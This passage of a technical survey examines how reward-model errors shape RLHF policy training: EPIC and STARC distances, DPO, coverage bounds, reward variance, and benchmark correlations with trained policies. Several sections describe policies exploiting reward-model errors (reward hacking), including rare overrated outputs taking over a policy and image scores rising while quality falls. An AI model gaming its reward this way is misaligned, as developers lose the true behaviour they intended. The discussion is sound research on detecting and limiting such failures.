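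For a single prompt, the EPIC distance between two rewards depends only on the correlation between their lists of scores. If all four answers count equally, proxy A is 0.349 from the true reward and proxy B is 0.355, so proxy A looks slightly better. If the answers are weighted by their reference probabilities, the distances are 0.384 and 0.361, so proxy B looks slightly better. Under both weightings the distances are close, even though one proxy leads to about twice the loss of the other.

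*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. It bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, which aims to avoid evaluating learned rewards on transitions unlike those they were trained on. DARD's correlation in the same test was 0.782.

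STARC covers the worst case over pairs of policies, so it is more like value equivalence for all policies than a loss designed for one policy. For a single prompt, its standard version is twice the equally weighted EPIC distance, so it doesn't distinguish between the two proxies either.

Both distances are also unaffected by the scale of the scores, which matters when $\beta$ is fixed. Halving all of proxy A's scores raises its objective from 0.22 to 0.64, and halving proxy B's raises its objective from 0.61 to 0.90, but neither distance changes. Much of the damage in the example therefore comes from exaggerated scores. Halving the scores leads to the same policy as doubling $\beta$ during training, so a developer can correct the exaggeration by tuning $\beta$ against a trustworthy evaluation, but no single $\beta$ can correct a reward model whose scores are exaggerated on only some prompts.

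### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues start from its rearranged form, which recovers the reward, apart from the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, from how the optimal policy differs from the reference. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

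$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In DPO, the policy is also the reward model. Its score for an output is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward can be expressed this way by some policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

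DPO's class of rewards is thus determined by its class of policies. The policy is always exactly optimal for its own implied reward, whereas the best policy for a separate reward model's scores may be one that the language model can't represent or that training doesn't find. DPO therefore solves the inner optimisation in Nikishin and colleagues' bilevel problem analytically.

The outer objective is still the likelihood of the labels, not the true reward of the resulting policy. If the policy can't distinguish sound confident answers from flawed ones, DPO makes the same mistake as before and raises their share to 58%. DPO can learn to favour only the sound ones if the policy can tell them apart, even where a smaller reward model would have confused them. This favours giving a reward model at least as much capacity as the policy, as NVIDIA did by building its judge on the policy's own model.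 DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, typically written by the reference policy, so it doesn't correct errors on outputs that only the trained policy would write.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, identified a different limitation. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that when the reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO and a broad family of similar losses cannot improve the policy on the second group without making it worse on the first. Since DPO and RLHF have the same solution when the policy class is unrestricted, the problem must lie at least partly in the KL-regularised objective. That objective multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ on every prompt, including those where the reference policy needed no change, even with a perfect reward model.

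## Proofs and tests on how reward errors affect policy training

The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective is the policy that training would reach if it optimised the objective perfectly. In practice, developers measure a reward model's error on outputs that the trained policy may rarely write, and they stop training after a limited number of steps.

### Low average error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret. Average error over the training data gives little weight to rare outputs, but a policy that maximises the learned reward can make those outputs common.

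Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on the possible damage. They measured the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs, and the *coverage* of any other policy $\pi$:

$$\epsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big],\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

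The coverage $C^\pi$ is 1 if $\pi$ and the reference policy are identical, and 10,000 if $\pi$ always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any attainable $C$ of 16 or more, any method that chooses outputs using only the reference policy and the reward model will in some cases get at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$ less true reward than a policy with coverage of at most $C$. If $C$ is 10,000 and the typical error $\epsilon$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that loss is a quarter of the scale. The average error can be small despite this loss because an error of a full point on a one-in-10,000 answer adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error.

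This is a worst case, and the same two quantities also limit the damage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under any policy is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. Combining this with the earlier bound on the loss from training with $\hat r$ gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}+\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\right)$$

A moderately accurate reward model is therefore safe if both policies stay close to the reference in this sense.

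The usual KL penalty doesn't ensure that. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time writes one particular output that the reference policy writes once in a billion times. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15, but its $C^\pi$ is about 100,000. If the reward model overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10 for almost no penalty.

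Whether this happens depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, loosening the KL penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high true reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high learned reward while earning no more true reward than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found that they looked light, so the heavy-tailed case is more a concern for future rewards than for those models.

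A different penalty, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the reference policy, controls coverage directly because it equals $C^\pi-1$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses it to train policies on fixed preference data. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proved in *Correlated Proxies* that if the learned and true rewards correlate under the reference policy, the learned reward minus a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

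For a single prompt the argument is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The learned reward is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error term, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Moving to a new policy can raise the average of that error term by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{gain in learned reward}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

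With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains 0.9 in learned reward at a $\chi^2$ of 1 must gain at least 0.375 in true reward. If it gains 1.1 in learned reward at a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, this approach achieved higher true reward than the standard penalty on action probabilities. The chi-squared version also tended to be less sensitive to the penalty's weight. For a language model that writes one output per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent under the same divergence, so only the switch to chi-squared matters.

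The guarantee requires a positive correlation to start with. In the earlier example of confident answers with rare disasters, the Bradley–Terry fit scored confident answers higher although their average true reward was lower. Its correlation with the true reward was negative before any policy training, so no penalty could have made that reward model useful.

Squared error, the standard measure of reward-model error, may be the wrong one for best-of-N selection. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as $N$ grew. Their own selection method, which adds a chi-squared penalty, avoided the fall. They also proved that ordinary best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable regret. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that this analysis relies on squared error, since doubling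 every score changes the squared error but not the selected output. When error is measured by pairwise win rates, best-of-N is optimal, though with a large $N$ it can still exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through *reward variance*:

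$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the reward model's scores for two outputs drawn from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives very different scores to outputs that the policy is likely to write. Ranking accuracy does not measure the size of these differences.

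The link to learning is easiest to see in a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every output. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Ignoring the KL penalty, policy-gradient training on one prompt changes the logit $z_y$ of output $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r]\big)$$

If the likely outputs have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. The other outputs have little effect because their $\pi(y)$ is tiny. The gradient's length is at most the square root of the reward variance.

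A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training is slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. The first theorem of Razin and colleagues rules that out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, is at least a constant times

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

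Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens with a softmax, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The constant also shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, so a 512-token maximum means dividing by about two million. The theorem shows how the minimum time grows as variance falls, but it doesn't predict how many training steps are needed.

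The second theorem shows that, for a tabular policy with any starting probabilities, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. In the proof, the first model ranks the outputs correctly, but its scores all lie within a tiny range. The second model gives one excellent output a high score and puts all the others in the wrong order far below it. Its learning time is at most proportional to one over the excellent output's starting probability if the KL penalty is small.

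The earlier example with four answers shows the effect. A reward model that outputs the true rewards divided by 1,000 still orders all six pairs correctly. A second model scores the best answer at 1 and the others close to 0 in reverse order, so it orders only three pairs correctly. At the start of training without a KL penalty, training on the second model raises the true reward about 340 times as fast as training on the first. With a million possible outputs instead of four, the second model would order at most 0.0002% of pairs correctly.

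Part of this comes only from the scale of the scores. With exact gradients, multiplying the first model's scores by 1,000 would fix it completely. With a KL penalty, scores this small would leave the policy close to where it started even after perfect optimisation. But Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model can also have low variance because most of its score range lies between the likely outputs and some high-scoring output that the policy almost never writes. Rescaling doesn't fix that, because the likely outputs' scores stay close together relative to the full range.

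More generally, they proved that a reward model with almost any level of accuracy can lead to either fast or slow learning. The effect of accuracy also depends on how the scores are used. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, because that method depends only on the order of the scores.

The third theorem, also for tabular policies with exact gradients, shows that the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a geometry problem has an excellent algebraic solution and an excellent geometric one. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic solution and the same low score to everything else, while another gives a high score only to the geometric solution. A policy that sometimes writes the algebraic solution but almost never the geometric one will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The reverse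 is true for a policy that sometimes writes the geometric solution but almost never the algebraic one. The difference in learning speed can be arbitrarily large, even when both starting policies earn the same average true reward.

### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward model, in place of human preferences. They then trained five other reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, the pair of outputs came from either the starting policy or the original dataset, and the five models differed in the share of pairs that came from the starting policy. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

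They made a sixth model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which preserves the order of the outputs for every prompt. They then put every reward on a common scale and trained the policy against each model and against ArmoRM directly.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
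| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward itself, which has lower variance than all five learned models. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their errors. At a given level of gold reward, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy was also smaller under the accurate models. The ranking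 of the reward models therefore depends on how long one trains the policy and how much one wants to limit its divergence from the starting policy.

The correlations across reward models after one epoch were:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in learned reward | Correlation with rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
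| Accuracy on dataset outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative figures for accuracy are less worrying than they look, because they come from only six reward models. One of the six was perfectly accurate by construction but gave almost no signal on half the prompts, which would slow training under any theory. Razin and colleagues also note that the relationship between accuracy and improvement varies with the choice of reward models.

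Pythia-2.8B also gave the strongest result for variance. In four variations with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation between variance and the rise in gold reward was between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated better in three of the four, at 0.73 to 0.89, but only at 0.29 in the fourth, where the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance. The correlation between variance and the rise in the learned reward was at least 0.66 in all four. Variance therefore predicts fairly well how fast a policy's learned reward will rise, but how much the true reward rises with it depends on accuracy.

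A second set of experiments used four public reward models and several starting policies. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the gold reward the most, by 0.32, while the others raised it by at most 0.28. For the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, RM-Tulu-V2-8B raised the gold reward the least, by 0.097, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised it the most, by 0.124. This fits the third theorem, since the best reward model depended on the starting policy. However, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for all three starting policies with roughly 3 billion parameters, though in one case its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

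### Using variance in practice

How to train a reward model for higher variance remains an open question. Multiplying the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest that training the reward model to leave a larger margin between preferred and rejected outputs might work better. Combining several reward models might also help, because outputs that get similar scores from one model may get different scores from another.

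Researchers have so far mostly used reward variance to choose prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and it samples high-variance prompts more often during training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies variance-based prompt selection to instruction-following tasks with rubric-based scores, and adapts the prompts to the current policy. Neither method changes the reward function.

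Some training methods normalise the scores for each prompt by dividing them by their standard deviation, so low variance no longer means a small update. Scores of 0.299, 0.300 and 0.301 produce the same update as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this is dangerous in image generation, where common reward models give nearly identical scores to different images for the same prompt. Normalising turns meaningless differences into most of the training signal. Low variance then leads to exploitation of the reward model instead of slow learning, and image quality deteriorates while the score keeps rising.

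### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, looked at individual errors and asked what each one does to policy-gradient training. Their theory covers a single prompt and *linear softmax* policies, in which each output's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and leaves out the KL penalty. They sort errors as follows:

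| Error in the learned reward | When it applies | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output scores above the best one | Any starting policy | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad output |
| Bad output gets a middling score | The policy starts out likelier to write it than the best output | Harmful: training may stall around it |
| Output has the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | It isn't the best output | Usually benign: the output gains no probability |
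| Very unlikely output has the wrong score | Training is short enough | Benign: the output hardly affects the updates |
| Mediocre output gets a low score | The policy starts out likelier to write it than the best output | Beneficial: training avoids a stall |

Reward errors on unlikely outputs can be benign for a limited training time, even though an overrated one-in-a-million answer can take over a policy by the end of training. The earlier exact solution describes that endpoint, while Shang and colleagues bound what happens up to a time $T$. The initial probability they allow for the affected outputs shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows. Suppose the features have length 1 and the reward is wrong by one point on some unlikely outputs. To guarantee that this shifts no more than 1% of the policy's probability by $T=1$, those outputs must start with a combined probability below about one in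 a million. For $T=2$, the limit is about four in a hundred billion. If the features of different outputs are also orthogonal, a logit can move by at most 0.5 in one unit of time, so the guarantee covers only modest changes to the policy and offers little assurance about long training runs.

The beneficial error is more surprising. Suppose a policy writes the best output 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.08. The best output exceeds it by 1.08 and the mediocre one by 0.88, but the update multiplies each of these by the output's probability:

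$$0.01\times1.08=0.011\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.50\times0.88=0.44$$

The mediocre output's logit therefore grows about 40 times as fast as the best output's, so the best output loses probability even though its logit is rising. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to that output's reward of 0.8. The best output is too rare to have much effect, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls.

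If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, only the best output scores above the average, so only its logit rises. Shang and colleagues proved that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time in reaching the best output if that output is rare enough at the start.

The proof shows that the best output's probability, which starts at some small $p$, keeps falling until the policy puts almost all its probability on the mediocre output. Escaping from there takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the error takes time of at most order $p^{-1}$. For a one-in-a-million output, leaving out the constants, the first bound is only about three times the second, although the actual delay may be longer than the proof guarantees. The theorem also requires the policy to begin with at least 88% of its probability on the mediocre output. The error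 helps only if the developer needs the best output, since in the example above, training on the true reward would reach 0.8 sooner.

Similarity between outputs can strengthen or reverse the effect. The main theorem assumes that the features of different outputs are orthogonal, so raising one output's logit does not change the others. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, raising the logit of one lowers the other's, and the policy may never reach the best output. If they have similar features, raising the mediocre output's logit also raises the best one's, and giving the mediocre output a lower reward can make training fail. A reasonable but incomplete proof probably shares many features with a complete one, so in language models the reward error could either help or hurt training.

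This result also limits what one can learn from reward variance at the start of training. In the example, the initial variance is 0.81 under the true reward and 0.04 under the reward with the beneficial error. Training on the true reward stalls because the variance collapses later, once the policy has concentrated on one output.

### When to give partial credit

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea on the practical question of whether an output that meets one of a task's two requirements should earn half the reward. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and added two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, from the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using either a reward of half a point for each constraint met or a reward of one point only for meeting both.

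When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. These results match the theory, with outputs that meet only the easier constraint corresponding to the mediocre output.

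The starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better, though. In some experiments with very unequal constraints, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The model also can't learn from the all-or-nothing reward unless some of its outputs meet both constraints. If it meets both once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight outputs per prompt, more than 99% of the groups of eight contain no success and provide no signal. Shang and colleagues cite other work that handles such cases by starting with partial credit and switching to the stricter reward later.

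### From these results to a training loss

In these results, as in value equivalence, a reward's quality depends on how it is used. The results also account for the starting policy and the training algorithm, whereas the exact solution assumes that training always succeeds. Shang and colleagues also use their error classes to adjust ranking accuracy for evaluating reward models. But the theorems on variance and mediocre outputs mostly concern how fast the policy learns, and none of them provides a loss for training a reward model.

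Reward variance alone would make a poor loss, because a reward model could increase it by exaggerating arbitrary differences. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own outputs, and it never produced the largest rise in gold reward.

A more principled candidate follows from the same mathematics. When a policy trains on $\hat r$ with exact gradients and no KL penalty, its expected true reward changes at the rate

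$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\phi}[r]=\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\phi}[r]\cdot\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\phi}[\hat r]$$

For a gradient of fixed length, this rate is highest when the learned reward's gradient points in the same direction as the true reward's. That is almost the gradient-matching condition of Abachi and colleagues. Estimating the true gradient for a language model would require true rewards for the current policy's outputs, which preference labels don't provide.

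Even with those rewards, the mediocre output would stall the policy. A reward model that matched the true gradient at every step would stall it just as the true reward does. Avoiding the stall requires choosing the reward by its effect over many updates, much as Nikishin and colleagues chose a dynamics model by the result of planning with it.

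## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

In theory, a reward model can rank outputs well and still train a poor policy. Developers nevertheless compare reward models mainly by accuracy on benchmarks, because the alternative is to train a policy with every candidate. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents a new way to train generative reward models and gives its main results as scores on seven benchmarks. Several groups have tested how well such scores predict a reward model's usefulness. They score a set of reward models, use each one to train a policy or pick outputs, and correlate the scores with the results.

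### Early results

*RewardBench* (2024), which set the pattern for these benchmarks, contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected output. A reward model's score is its accuracy in ranking the preferred output higher. Chen and colleagues argued in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) that better reward models don't always yield better language models. Wen and colleagues (2024) examined whether accuracy on such benchmarks correlates with later performance. Shang and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that the correlation is often weak.

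Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with nine popular reward models. The starting policy for all nine, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired each prompt's highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen one and trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

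Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried on human preference data, plain ranking accuracy best predicted the votes on the trained policies. Overall, scores on their new benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one domain during training.

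With nine reward models, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, and with so many candidates some will correlate strongly by chance. Their training method favours accuracy too, because the reward model only has to pick a good response out of 16. This is close to best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters, and the policy never searches for outputs that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that an online algorithm might need a reward model with different properties.

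### Picking outputs and training policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses with the same benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

RewardBench 2 tested best-of-N sampling by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. This is the strongest evidence for accuracy benchmarks, although the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

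They then trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, which roughly matched a version of Tulu trained with DPO.

Some of the reward models with the highest scores did much worse than that. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, and when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The first mismatch lowered performance more, even when the two starting models were closely related. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, yet reward models built on the Llama version often failed to improve a Tulu policy. Other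 benchmarks showed the same split between best-of-N and PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

However, the reward model and the policy do not always need to share a base model. In the experiments by Shang and colleagues described below, a reward model built on Llama produced the largest gain for a Qwen policy.

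Benchmarks can also mislead about best-of-N. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and generative reward models from the same base models on the same data. The generative models write criteria for each prompt and then a score. The Bradley–Terry models scored higher on RewardBench, 86.3% to 84.3% at the smaller size and 89.9% to 87.2% at the larger. But the generative models did better in 18 of 20 comparisons when both kinds were used to pick the best of eight responses. They also scored higher on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses. So the choice of benchmark can decide which reward model looks better, even when the training data and base model are the same.

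*PRMB* (2026) compares benchmarks for a narrow use, choosing replies in long counselling conversations. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. That gap is too small to favour either benchmark, and the best-of-N results measure only how closely the chosen replies resemble a reference counsellor's.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classes of reward error to design a measure that doesn't count every ranking mistake equally. *Harm-aware accuracy* (HAcc) ignores a mistake if the rejected output scores below the policy's average, since training would rarely make that output more common:

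$$\mathrm{HAcc}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in\mathcal S}\mathbb 1\Big[\hat r(x,y_r)<\max\big\{\hat r(x,y_c),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of several outputs that the starting policy generates for prompt $x$. Replacing the maximum with $\hat r(x,y_c)$ gives plain accuracy. If a prompt has several rejected outputs, only the highest-scoring one counts.

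The earlier example with four answers shows the difference. Proxy A's only mistake is to score the good answer at 4 and the best one at 2. The reference policy's average score under proxy A is 1.5, so the mistake still counts, and HAcc stays at five pairs out of six. Under proxy B the average is 0.78, and all three of its mistakes involve rejected answers that score 0.1 or less, so none of them count and its accuracy rises from three pairs to all six. HAcc ranks proxy B above proxy A, and proxy B did lead to the higher true reward.

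The measure has a blind spot, though. If every labelled output scores below the policy's average, HAcc is 100% whatever their order.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by how likely the policy is to generate the pair's two outputs, since errors on unlikely outputs should matter less. To avoid penalising long outputs, they used $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the output's length. The weights did not help consistently.

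To test the measures, they trained each of four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the algorithm was RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward model, both to label the pairs and to judge the trained policies. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the rise in gold reward. They also calculated a *regret*, the percentage of the best available rise that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

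The following correlations and regrets were recalculated from published results. The last column uses plain accuracy, again with ArmoRM's labels, but on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the prompts used for policy training.

| Starting policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (regret 26%) | 0.29 (0%) | −0.24 (28%) |
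| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 (18%) | 0.39 (0%) | −0.40 (24%) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.19 (22%) | −0.89 (25%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.18 (6%) |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped for the two Llama policies. For OLMo it barely changed the correlation and led to a worse choice of reward model. For Qwen it changed almost nothing, probably because that policy had no instruction training, which would make its average score so low that few rejected outputs fall below it. Both zeros in the table come from one reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which moved from second place to first. No correlation reached 0.4, and Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models robustly remains an open problem.

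The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on a public leaderboard, because for OLMo the reward models that did best on RewardBench 2 prompts tended to produce the smallest gains, and the most accurate one produced the smallest gain. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't fix this, since on these prompts the same reward model scores highest for every policy. Shang and colleagues recommend evaluating reward models on prompts similar to those used for policy training.

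The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it trains. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, one of the 13, gave OLMo a larger gain than any other reward model did. With Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered the gold reward by 1.9 points, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT judge preferred the resulting Llama policy to the untrained one less than 1% of the time. Plain accuracy can't reflect this difference because it is the same for every policy. Harm-aware accuracy can differ between policies, but it was 85% for both.

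### When the label is right and the reason is wrong

For generative reward models, one can also check the written reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

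Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference one. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with human critiques, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge might prefer the right answer for its bullet points when people preferred it for its sympathetic tone. A policy trained with that judge can earn reward by adding bullet points.

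Their stricter measure counts a judge's verdict as correct only if both the label and the reason are right. Across the judges they tested, its correlation with the trained policies' average performance was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, recalculating from the published scores of the other six judges gives 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy, so label accuracy also looks useful, though less so than the stricter measure.

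A more controlled comparison in the same work supports the stricter measure. Lai and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model on the same preference data. They rewarded the first for correct labels and the second only when both the label and the reason were correct. At the larger size, the two judges had equal label accuracy on one benchmark, and the second was ahead by 0.8 and 3.9 points on the other two. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 on the final tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first. The reference explanations gave the second judge extra information, so the experiment doesn't show that preference labels alone could produce the same gain.

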